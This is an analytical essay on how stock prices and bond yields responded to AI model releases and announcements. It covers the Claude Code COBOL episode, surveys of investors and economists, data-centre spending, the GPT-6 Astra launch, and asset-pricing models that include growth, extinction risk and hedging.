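In February 2026, a product announcement that included no new test scores moved share prices. Many banks and insurers still run essential systems in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Few programmers know it well, so companies such as IBM and Accenture earn money by maintaining these systems and slowly replacing them. Anthropic said that its coding tool, Claude Code, could help modernise them. IBM's shares then had their steepest one-day drop since 2000, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026).

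Gong ran an event study on 31 companies, with February 24 as day 0. He compared eight companies that service old computer systems and 16 financial companies that may depend on such systems with seven software and cloud companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce. The average cumulative abnormal returns were:

| Group | Days 0 to +1 | Days −1 to +1 | Days −3 to +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service companies | −0.92% | −6.39% | −7.63% |
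| Financial companies | +0.26% | −2.61% | −4.80% |
| Software and cloud companies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The service companies lost the most, as we'd expect if investors thought AI would take over work those companies charge for. Almost all of the fall came on February 23, when CNBC covered the story. An analyst who looked only at day 0 to day +1 would have found a loss of less than 1%.

The zeros in the last row are there by construction, because Gong used the average return of the software and cloud companies as the market return in his formula. They don't show whether software shares held steady. If software shares also fell, his method subtracted that fall from the other groups' losses, and the service companies lost more than 6.39% in absolute terms. Trading picked up almost as much in the software group as in the service group, so the news may well have affected both.

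Gong also found that service companies did 2.6 percentage points worse than the others, after allowing for how often each company's filings mentioned old technology. The t-statistic was −1.95, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the 31 companies as independent. IBM alone accounts for an eighth of the service group. Gong calls the exercise exploratory, which seems right.

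The financial companies lost 2.61% relative to software, which is hard to explain if investors were working out who would gain and who would lose. A bank that can replace its old systems more cheaply should be worth more. Investors may have worried about the disruption of replacing the systems, or bank shares may have fallen because of news unrelated to Anthropic, which a benchmark of software companies does not filter out.

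### What investors respond to

These three episodes make inattention a weak explanation for the muted market reaction to o1 and o3. Investors sold shares in Nvidia over a claim about training costs, in Chinese developers over a new competitor, and in IBM over a tool for rewriting old code. None was as large a technical advance as o3, but investors could easily see whose profits each one threatened, which they could not tell from o3's test scores.

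All three were also bad news for the companies whose shares moved most. An AI advance can hurt a few easily identified companies, while the gains often go to unlisted companies or are spread among everyone who uses the product. R1 should have helped the large technology companies that spend heavily on chips, and Meta and Amazon did rise slightly while the market fell. But Microsoft and Alphabet, which also buy a lot of chips, fell by more than the market. If it is usually this hard to tell which listed companies will gain, an advance that is good for the economy could cause a few share prices to fall sharply and none to rise visibly.

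Investors could still have overlooked o3. It was announced in a technical livestream on the Friday before Christmas, while R1 had a week of growing publicity before Nvidia's stock fell. Investors sometimes pay attention to AI news, but that doesn't show they were paying attention that afternoon.

These episodes are also well known because prices moved, so they can't show how often investors respond to news about costs, competitors or products. There may have been dozens of similar announcements that were forgotten because share prices didn't move. A fair test would list AI announcements in advance, sort them by whether they contained news about any company's profits, and compare stock returns after the two kinds. If prices moved as little after most of the announcements about profits as they did after o3, the lack of a reaction to o3 would need no special explanation.

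## Third explanation: investors doubted transformative AI

Investors who sold IBM over a tool for rewriting COBOL were clearly willing to act on AI news, but they only had to believe that a maintenance business would lose customers. To buy the whole market because of o3, they would have had to believe that AI would transform the economy, and perhaps they didn't believe that.

### Four beliefs behind one price

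Investors can doubt transformative AI in several ways, and a share price doesn't distinguish them. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if AI did nothing for the company, and it trades at about $102. Investors could have arrived at that price from any of four states of mind:

| State of mind | How it leads to a price of about $102 |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | Investors see a 2% chance that transformative AI arrives soon and doubles the share's value. |
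| Late | Investors are sure it is coming, but in 50 years. It will then add $100 to the share's value, which is worth about $2 today at a discount rate of 8%. |
| Ordinary | Investors expect AI to help about as much as earlier technologies did, which adds 2% to the company's profits. |
| Not considered | Investors have no view. They extend the company's recent growth into the future, and the answer happens to be $102. |

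These groups of investors would each react differently to a capability jump. As in the earlier example, raising their probability from 2% to 4% would take the price to $104. If the jump brought the date forward by ten years, the price would rise to about $104.60. Investors who see AI as an ordinary technology would care only whether the new model will sell. Those who have never considered the question wouldn't react until something forced them to think about it, and the price could then move a lot at once.

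The best way to tell these groups of investors apart is to ask them. Asking for a probability and a date would separate those who think transformative AI is unlikely from those who expect it late. Those who see AI as an ordinary technology would forecast modest growth even when told to assume that very capable AI had arrived. Those who haven't thought about transformative AI would probably change their answers a lot if the interviewer reworded the questions.

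Option prices can help a little in telling whether investors see a small chance of an enormous gain or are sure of a modest one. An option to buy Nvidia's shares at five times today's price pays off only in an extreme boom, so it should cost more in the first case.

### Forecasts of economic growth

*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a survey the economist Basil Halperin helped run found that most people, from the general public to AI researchers, expect AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. The survey is almost certainly the one in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which Halperin co-wrote.

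The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and 401 members of the public. They answered the questions between October 2025 and February 2026, taking eight hours on average. One question asked for the average annual growth of American GDP over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. The median forecast for the period to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5% in every group, including the AI professionals.

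The half-point seems to be the gap between the survey's 2.5% and the about 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect. If so, it only loosely measures what people expect from AI, because the two sets of forecasters could differ for other reasons. Growth was already 2.4% in 2025.

The survey by Karger and colleagues also asked people to assume that AI had become extremely capable. In the rapid scenario, one of three for 2030, AI does better than humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that once took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. When they assumed it would happen, their median growth forecast rose only to 3.3% for 2030 and 3.5% for 2050.

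The typical economist thought such AI was possible but expected it to add only about one percentage point to growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the reasons economists gave. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centres take years to build, and the need for human labour would still hold back some industries. These are reasons to see AI as an important but ordinary technology.

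The disagreements among respondents fit this too. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a finding that only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts came from disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Respondents mostly disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

An investor with the economists' beliefs should react little to a launch. Suppose company profits grow as fast as the economy forever, and investors discount them at 8% after inflation. If growth is 3.5% instead of 2.5%, the price formula given at the start multiplies share values by (0.08 − 0.025)/(0.08 − 0.035), or 1.22. A launch that raises the chance of the rapid scenario from 14% to 16% then lifts the index by about 0.4%, less than half of a normal day's movement. Even a launch that made investors certain of the rapid scenario would lift it by less than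 20%.

The AI professionals' median forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario was 5.3%. At that figure, share values would roughly double, and the same two-point change would lift the index by 1.8%. The size of the reaction can therefore depend more on what investors expect capable AI to do than on whether they expect it to arrive.

The survey has two weaknesses as evidence about markets. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted (about 3%) completed it, and investors were not one of the groups surveyed. Roytburg suggests that the market aggregates the views of the general public, but people with more money have more influence on prices, and most of the public doesn't trade shares on AI news.

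### What investors and analysts expect

Bank of America asks fund managers every month which risk worries them most. An AI bubble was the top answer in August 2026, chosen by about 32% (Mint, *Investors ditch semiconductor bets as AI bubble fears rise*), and again in November, chosen by 34% (EconoTimes, *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk*, 2026).

In Bank of America's October survey of 161 managers, 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not. Yet the managers who held more technology shares than their benchmark outnumbered those who held fewer by 37 percentage points, the widest margin since August 2020. Some of those who held more probably expected a bubble and wanted to own the shares until it burst.

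A manager who fears a bubble thinks that AI shares may cost more than their future profits justify. The same manager can still expect AI to transform the economy, as railways did even though they ruined many of their investors.

Robocap, a fund manager that invests in AI and robotics, commissioned a survey that asked more directly about AI progress. In May 2026, a research company surveyed 100 senior investors at pension funds, insurers and similar institutions. Financial Investigator's *Robocap* (2026) reports that 96% expected a tenfold increase in computing power to bring a breakthrough in what AI can do. Cheesley's *Pro Investors Think AI-Induced Growth Booster Is Close* (2026) reports that they also expected AI's productivity gains to drive about 22% of global growth. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, that share is about 0.7 percentage points.

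Robocap benefits when investors are excited about AI, so we should be wary of the 96%. But the same bias makes the modest growth figure more believable. Much like the economists, these investors expected AI to get far better and the economy to grow a little faster.

Other investors may not have thought much about transformative AI. Most investors surveyed by the asset manager Janus Henderson saw AI as a lasting force, but many believed they had little or no money in it (McNurney 2026). Some of them were probably wrong, since anyone with an American index fund owns a good deal of Nvidia and Microsoft. Investors who don't know they own AI shares are unlikely to have a considered view on when AI will transform the economy.

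Professional analysts can also leave transformative AI out of their valuations without noticing. An analyst typically forecasts a company's profits for five or ten years and assumes steady growth after that. At a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%, about 62% of a share's value comes from the years after the tenth and depends on that one assumption. An analyst who assumes 3% out of habit gets the same price as one who has studied AI closely and concluded that it won't matter.

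Analysts' forecasts of spending on AI data centres are more revealing because they give a figure for each year. Westwood, an investment manager, notes that forecasts for 2029 and 2030 had risen proportionally less than those for 2026 to 2028. Analysts apparently expected the boom to slow down, which would be strange if they thought AI was about to transform the economy. But companies say little about their plans more than a year or two ahead, so analysts may be slow to update their forecasts for later years.

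### What AI companies' spending implies

The companies that build the data centres seem to expect more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital investments in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 add up to $755 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates how much more productive AI would have to be for this spending to break even.

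They assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year. If the five companies were only replacing worn-out equipment in 2022, they owned 155/0.25, or $620 billion of it. In the standard model that Wachter and Wachter use, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to its productivity. So if productivity rises by a factor of M, the companies will want 620 × M. Between 2024 and 2027 they have to buy the extra equipment and also replace what wears out:

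Total spending = 620 × (0.25 + M + 3 × 0.25 × M − 1)

Actual and expected spending for those four years comes to $2,452 billion, which gives an M of about 2.7. If AI hasn't become at least 2.7 times as productive, the companies are losing money on their investments. If the equipment lasts six years instead of four, the same formula gives an M of about 2.3.

A factor of 2.7 would add about five percentage points to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance. If both happen, GDP is 58 points higher by 2030 and AI makes up 39% of the economy.

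But only the five points follow from the spending. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, which they justify by how widely AI forecasts vary. Five points by 2030 is a little over one point a year. That is more than the survey's half-point, but an ordinary technology could produce that kind of growth. So the companies' spending so far doesn't require anyone to believe in transformative AI.

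Their long-run estimate comes from share prices and at first looks like evidence that investors do expect a transformation. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of the index's price. If investors demand a return of 8% after inflation, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute this growth to further jumps in AI productivity, with a 4% chance of one each year.

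However, American companies also pay their shareholders by buying back shares, which raises dividends per share even when total profits don't grow any faster. If buybacks equal 2% of the index's value each year, total payments need to grow by only about 5%. If investors also accept a return of 6% instead of 8%, the required growth drops to 3%, and the same share prices are compatible with quite ordinary expectations.

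Executives' beliefs may also differ from those of shareholders. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* calls the spending a good measure of what AI firms believe, but adds that the calculation requires various assumptions, for example about market power. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that executives may be caught up in a bubble, like the telecoms companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each company may also be building in the expectation that it will be the sole survivor, but even then Wachter and Wachter's method gives factors between 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle.

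Fund managers are less confident than the executives. In Bank of America's September survey, the share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by 33 percentage points, which equalled the record.

### GPT-6 Astra

Investors had almost certainly considered AGI by September 3, 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing that day with those words. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That Sunday, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI.

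In the earlier model, a launch that raised the chance of AGI from 10% to 50% would have lifted a chipmaker's shares by 67%. The actual moves were much smaller. September 8 was the first trading day after Huang's post, because of a public holiday.

| Company | After the launch | September 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | more than +8% | – |
| AMD | +4.5% | – |
| Nvidia | +3.0% | −2% |
| Microsoft | +0.7% | – |
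| Broadcom | −3.2% | – |
| CoreWeave | – | +15% or +11.7% |
| SoftBank | – | +2% |

The figures for the days after the launch come from iProUP, an Argentine business site, which warns that company results, interest rates and American employment figures also moved technology shares at the time. It attributes Broadcom's fall mainly to its own results and revenue forecast. The September 8 figures come from Roytburg's article in *Fortune*, but finanzen.at's *Why CoreWeave Stock Soared 12% Today* (2026) puts CoreWeave's closing gain at 11.7%. *Fortune* may have used a price from earlier in the day. By the following afternoon CoreWeave had fallen back about 4%, according to finanzen.ch's *CoreWeave Aktie News* (2026).

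Investors probably learned very little from Huang's post. He sells the chips that OpenAI trained Astra on, and by *Fortune*'s count he had declared AGI twice before. Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% after he did so in March.

Gil Luria, who leads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the market was responding but people were looking at the wrong company. He thinks Astra gave OpenAI the best model for the first time in about a year, so investors bought shares in the companies that depend most on OpenAI. Oracle has a contract worth about $300 billion to supply OpenAI with computing, SoftBank owns part of OpenAI, and CoreWeave rents out data centres. Luria thinks traders sell Nvidia shares to fund these purchases because Nvidia is already so large that nobody believes its growth can continue.

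These companies' shares can move a lot on a small change in expectations, especially if the companies have large debts. Suppose a company has data centres worth $100 billion and owes $75 billion, so its shares are worth $25 billion. If the data centres become 3% more valuable, the shareholders gain $3 billion, or 12%. Worries about CoreWeave's debt had depressed its shares for months, so investors could have pushed them up by 11.7% just because OpenAI looked a little more likely to pay its bills.

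If Luria is right, Astra supports the second explanation. On his account, investors moved money between companies based on which ones they expected to profit, and they didn't need an opinion on AGI to do that. His account also counts against the idea that investors had priced in everything, since they can't have been sure that OpenAI would regain the lead.

But the evidence for his reading is thin. Finanzen.at found no news about CoreWeave that day and credited a partnership between two other companies, Nebius and Palantir. Microsoft's tiny gain is less of a problem because its stake in OpenAI is a small part of its value. A better test would be whether Alphabet, a direct competitor, did worse than other technology companies on the same days.

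Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI, which he judges by whether it can match the versatility of a well-educated adult. For example, he asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he supervised it for three hours. GPT-5.6 is an earlier model than Astra, so this is weak evidence about Astra's abilities. Halperin expects the next five years to be like "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard". He sees no sign in real interest rates that investors expect a singularity, meaning runaway growth.

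His reading mostly supports the third explanation, though he thinks investors are right to doubt transformative AI. It also partly supports the second, because he thinks competition could make OpenAI and Anthropic more like Uber and Lyft, which are much less profitable than Google or Apple.

Bank of America surveyed 190 fund managers from September 4 to 10, just after the launch, while people were arguing about whether AGI had arrived. The share who expected the world economy to speed up over the next 12 months was only 8 percentage points larger than the share who expected it to slow down, as NDTV Profit's *BofA Global Fund Manager Survey* reports. In August the gap had been 14 points. Half of the managers expected growth below its long-term trend.

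The managers surveyed still had faith in AI as a business. The share who thought the big technology companies would not announce spending cuts in 2026 rose from 71% to 79%. The share who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk fell from 32% to 28%, but with about 190 respondents, a change that small could easily be chance. Each manager could also name only one risk, and more of them had started to worry about bond yields, which may have drawn answers away from the AI bubble.

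These answers would be hard to explain if investors had already priced in AGI before Astra came out, because someone who was sure that machines would soon outperform people at most work would presumably expect faster growth. The managers' answers fit investors who see AI as a very profitable but ordinary technology. But the growth question covered only 12 months, so a manager who expected AI to transform the economy later, in 2035 for example, could have given the same answer.

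## What belief in transformative AI would do to share prices and bond yields

Belief in transformative AI may not raise share prices across the whole stock market, contrary to the assumption behind the explanations so far. Interest rates would probably rise along with profits, and in the opening example of a $100 share, a higher discount rate cancelled out the whole gain from faster growth.

### Faster growth and the discount rate

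Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. If everyone expects this, lenders become scarce and the interest rate goes up. In the simplest model, where everyone is alike and knows the future, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ measures impatience, or how much people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit next year. γ measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people consume more. If γ is 2, someone who consumes 1% more gets about 2% less benefit from an extra dollar. So if consumption grows by 2% a year, an extra dollar does people about 4% less good next year than this year. They will lend only if the interest rate makes up for both this drop and their impatience.

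If dividends grow as fast as consumption, we can put this r into the share price formula from the start, P = D₁/(r − g), and divide by the dividend:

price/dividend = 1/(r − g) = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

Faster growth therefore raises share prices if γ is below 1 and lowers them if γ is above 1. With ρ at 4%, a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 5% has these effects:

| γ | Real interest rate | Price/dividend ratio |
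|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% → 6.5% | 33 → 67 |
| 1 | 6% → 9% | 25 → 25 |
| 2 | 8% → 14% | 17 → 11 |

The news is the same in every row, but share prices double in the first, don't move in the second and fall by a third in the last. A temporary boom would move share prices in the same directions, but by less.

Economists often use the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, which is 1/γ in this model. It measures how readily people shift their spending from one year to another when interest rates change. In the formula, growth lowers share prices when σ is less than one. In an appendix to *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish state this condition backwards, as an elasticity "greater than one, rather than less than one". They repeat the wording in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), but follow it with an example that fits the formula. They cite an estimate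 of 0.1 for σ, based on the behaviour of mortgage borrowers, and conclude that growth would make share prices fall strongly. With σ at 0.1, γ is 10 and the price/dividend ratio in the table's scenario would fall from 4.5 to 2.0. The wording looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect their main point, that share prices could move in either direction.

Chow and colleagues' own data suggest the opposite of the mortgage estimate. They compared growth forecasts with real interest rates across dozens of countries and found that a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth went with an average rise of about half a point in the real rate. Taken literally, that makes γ about 0.5, and share prices would double. But they don't put much weight on the exact figure, and growth forecasts explained only a small part of the differences in interest rates. Serious estimates of γ run from about 0.5 to 10, so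 nobody can say with confidence whether news of faster growth should raise or lower the stock market as a whole.

Shares in particular companies are easier to predict. A commenter on the appendix argued for watching chipmakers because AI would probably raise their profits by more than other companies' and few of them are privately owned. He added that Nvidia's shares had risen about 161% in under a year. But the discount rate also affects Nvidia's share price. In the last row of the table, a chipmaker's dividend growth would have to rise from 2% to 8% just to keep its price/dividend ratio at 17. No company can outgrow the economy forever, so its dividends would actually have to grow even faster for a limited time.

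### Extinction risk and hedging

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, which would make all shares worthless. If δ is the chance of this each year, investors discount future money by that much more:

price/dividend = 1/(ρ + δ + (γ − 1)g)

With γ at 1 and ρ at 4%, a 1% yearly chance of extinction lowers the ratio from 25 to 20. Extinction risk can also offset a large rise in expected growth, leaving share prices unchanged. Suppose γ is 0.5 and investors learn that growth will rise from 2% to 5% but that extinction now has a 1.5% chance of happening each year. The growth news alone would double share prices. With both pieces of news, the ratio is 1/(0.04 + 0.015 − 0.025), or about 33, the same as before.

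A disaster that investors survive has a different effect, because they will still want money afterwards. Andrews and Farboodi cite Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which argues that the prospect of such a disaster could make AI shares more valuable. Someone who fears losing income to AI can buy AI shares as a hedge, since the shares would pay off when that person needed the money.

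Suppose a worker sees a 10% chance that AI will halve her income and raise the value of an AI share from $100 to $200. The share is worth $110 on average. But if γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her once her income has halved. Ignoring interest, she would therefore pay 0.1 × 200 × 2 + 0.9 × 100, or $130. An analyst who overlooked hedging would infer from that price that investors saw a 30% chance of the AI boom.

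Hedging also makes the share price more sensitive to news. If a launch raised the worker's probability from 10% to 12%, she would pay $136, which is 4.6% more than before. The increase would be only 1.8% for someone who cared only about the average payoff. So if many investors hold AI shares as a hedge, the small reactions to o1 and o3 suggest an even smaller change in their beliefs. However, the hedge works only if listed companies get the profits, and it is useless against extinction.

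### Why real interest rates may be easier to interpret

Faster growth and extinction risk can push share prices in opposite directions, but both raise real interest rates. This is the main reason Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices as a measure of what investors expect from AI. In the example where the price/dividend ratio stayed at 33, the real rate would rise from 5% to 8%. Chow and colleagues also point out that a government might nationalise a company that built transformative AI, or that the company might have promised to give away profits above some limit. Its shareholders could then gain little even if the technology made everyone else richer.

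Investors can measure real interest rates using the yields on inflation-protected government bonds, called TIPS in the United States. A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it today and holding it until it is repaid, so yields fall when bond prices rise. Chow and colleagues use bonds with at least ten years left until repayment because short-term rates mostly reflect central banks' efforts to manage inflation and recessions.

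There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, and education is a kind of saving. These are studies of individuals, and nobody has observed how a whole society saves when it expects to die out.

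The link between growth and interest rates has exceptions. If people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', and everyone becomes ten times richer together, an extra dollar is worth as much to them as before, so they have no new reason to borrow. New products could also break the link. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Ten times as much of today's food would soon make an extra dollar nearly worthless, but if AI produced cures that no amount of money can buy today, people might save more to afford them.

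Uncertainty matters too. When growth is uncertain, the formula becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²Var

where Var is the variance of growth. People put money aside in case things go badly, and this lowers the interest rate. With γ at 2, a one-point rise in expected growth adds two points to the real rate. To cancel that, the standard deviation of yearly growth would have to rise from, say, 2% to about 10%. That would be far more uncertainty than rich countries are used to, but it isn't absurd for a technology that might either enrich people or put them out of work.

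These exceptions complicate Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument that low real rates mean investors don't expect transformative AI soon. They matter even more for studies of how yields change around AI news, because yields have moved in the opposite direction from the one the simple theory predicts.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied bonds because a bond's payments are fixed in advance. When a bond's price changes, investors have probably changed how much they value future money, whereas a share price can also change because investors expect different profits.

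The 30 releases in the July 2026 version of their study come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where users vote on which of two answers is better. The sample includes GPT-4, o1-preview and o3-mini, but not the larger o3. More than half of the release dates fall in 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi estimated the average change in yields for each day from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, then added up the changes. They did the same with 30 days on either side. Where two releases were close together, they used a regression to split the day's change between the two.

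Yields fell, by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) for some types of bond, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. This is a substantial move. If the yield on a 20-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity falls by ten basis points, its price rises by about 2%.

The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Early access for outside testers probably doesn't explain this, because METR, one of the testing organisations, had a version of GPT-4.5 only seven days before the public did. The early start is a reason to suspect that something else contributed to the fall.

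Andrews and Farboodi used three tests to check whether chance could explain the results:

- They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and checked how often yields moved as much around these. The test assumes that companies' choice of dates within a year is as good as random.
- They kept the release dates but shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for companies timing releases in response to each other, but it leaves out the eight most recent releases.
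- They ranked the releases by how much yields changed and by how much AGI forecasts changed, then checked whether the two rankings agreed.

The forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Forecasters estimate when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13.

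Because the tests cover many maturities, as well as both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS, some low p-values would turn up by luck. This table gives the p-values after correcting for that:

| Test | Releases | ±15 days | ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | All | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Shifted yields | All | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Random dates | AGI forecast moved closer | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Shifted yields | AGI forecast moved closer | 0.030 | 0.120 |
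| Random dates | AGI forecast moved away | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Shifted yields | AGI forecast moved away | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rankings | All | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The correction doesn't account for having tested two windows. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller p-value in a row accounts for this. Doing so gives p-values of 0.078 and 0.160 for all releases together, which are not significant at the 5% level, and 0.014 and 0.060 for the releases that brought AGI forecasts closer. The case for a reaction therefore depends heavily on separating releases by how they moved Metaculus forecasts.

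A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, especially when both are small. The ranking test addresses this more directly. For ten-year TIPS, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 over the shorter window, so yields tended to fall most when forecasters shortened their AGI timelines most. Over the longer window, the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

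The falls around good-news releases held up fairly well in other checks. They persisted when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three releases, though they sometimes lost significance. They also appeared in 2023, 2024 and 2025 separately. For long-term bonds, they remained significant after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. They were also significant compared with the days around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions.

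Share prices reacted much less clearly. Moves in the S&P 500 and Nvidia did not stand out from those around random dates, except briefly early in the window. But share prices vary so much over 61 trading days that an average gain of 2% in the index or 5% in Nvidia could have gone unnoticed. With the daily standard deviations assumed earlier, the standard error over 30 releases is about 1.4% for the index and 3.6% for Nvidia, even if the windows did not overlap.

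### What the falls would mean in the simple model

If higher expected growth raises real rates, a fall in real rates should mean that investors expect less growth. With γ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, and investors would have no use for a bond's payments in either case. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by γ but not the probability.

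Over 30 releases, these add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth or 2.93 points in the yearly probability of extinction or abundance. Both totals are hard to believe. Investors who expected 2% growth in 2022 would have ended up expecting about 0.5%. To fall by 2.93 points, the yearly probability must have started at 2.93% or higher, and 2.93% a year amounts to a 45% chance of extinction or abundance within 20 years. Yet the ten-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, and subtracting 2.93 from that leaves a negative number to cover both impatience and growth. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

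There is also evidence that extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. If everyone dies, ordinary Treasuries and TIPS become equally worthless, so a change in the probability of extinction should move both prices in the same proportion. Instead, long-term ordinary Treasuries gained relative to TIPS, possibly because investors also expected lower inflation.

Yields did not fall over the period as a whole. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported that 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007 in May 2026, and that analysts partly blamed investment in AI. Technology companies had borrowed $250 billion that year for data centres and other purposes, and lenders who buy those companies' bonds have less money for Treasuries. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest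 Rates*, expect this borrowing to be large and persistent. MSCI is more doubtful in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), because AI companies have started to pay higher rates relative to the government, which makes their bonds a weaker substitute for Treasuries. Yields can fall around each release and still rise overall if other news pushes them up in between.

### Open and closed models

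Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's sample are closed. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* adds open-weight models, for a total of 47 (23 open and 24 closed). He uses a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release.

Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points after closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 after open ones, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). TIPS yields moved in the same directions, but by about half as much. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and he could not distinguish the average effect from zero.

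The evidence for a rise after open releases is weaker than the evidence for a gap between open and closed releases. In several of his checks, including one that controls for other news, the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend. He also tried dividing the models in four other ways, such as by test scores and country of origin, and none made a consistent difference. The p-value for the gap between open and closed releases stays below 0.05 even if we multiply it by five to allow for all five ways of dividing the models.

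Forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved by similar amounts after releases of open and closed models. If investors had been reacting to AGI getting closer, yields should have moved the same way after both. Investors may instead have been reacting to who would profit or need to borrow. A closed model mostly benefits a few large companies that can fund much of their own investment. An open model lets thousands of smaller firms build their own systems, and many would have to borrow, which could push interest rates up. Björkegren offers this as one possibility among several.

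The two studies disagree about whether changes in AGI forecasts matter. Andrews and Farboodi's main result depends on whether a release brought AGI closer, but this made no meaningful difference in Björkegren's study. Combining open and closed models could hide an effect if good news lowers yields after closed releases and raises them after open ones. Björkegren's estimates point slightly in that direction but are extremely imprecise.

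His results for shares are inconclusive. In 2023 and 2024, the S&P 500, Nvidia and four other large technology companies all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When he added releases from 2025, the difference shrank to about zero for the S&P 500 and reversed for Google and Amazon.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In the simple model, everyone gains equally from growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper in which the economist Caleb Maresca drops that assumption. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe bonds falls to almost zero.

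AI can lower bond yields because it shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. Suppose half of all consumption belongs to shareholders and half to workers, who save only in bonds. AI raises the growth of shareholders' consumption from 2% to 10% a year and lowers the growth of workers' consumption from 2% to zero, so the economy grows by 5%. If everyone were alike, with ρ at 4% and γ at 2, the real rate would rise from 8% to 14%. But if workers' saving sets the rate on bonds, that rate falls from 8% to 4%. This simplified example works only if something stops shareholders from borrowing heavily at 4% against their future wealth.

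Shares wouldn't necessarily soar in Maresca's model either. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. If dividends grew by 11% a year, in line with the economy, shares would sell for at most 1/(0.20 − 0.11), or about 11 times their dividends. Dividends might grow faster than that as income moved from workers to owners, but the model still shows how very rapid economic growth could leave share prices looking ordinary.

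Theory alone can't establish whether interest rates would rise or fall, though. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) uses a different model, in which AI also takes income away from workers and the expectation of transformative AI raises interest rates substantially.

In Ricardo Caballero's explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise, rich people save a larger share of what they have, so if AI makes them richer, their extra saving pushes interest rates down. Low rates then support high share prices and more investment in AI. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one doesn't require anyone to become poorer.

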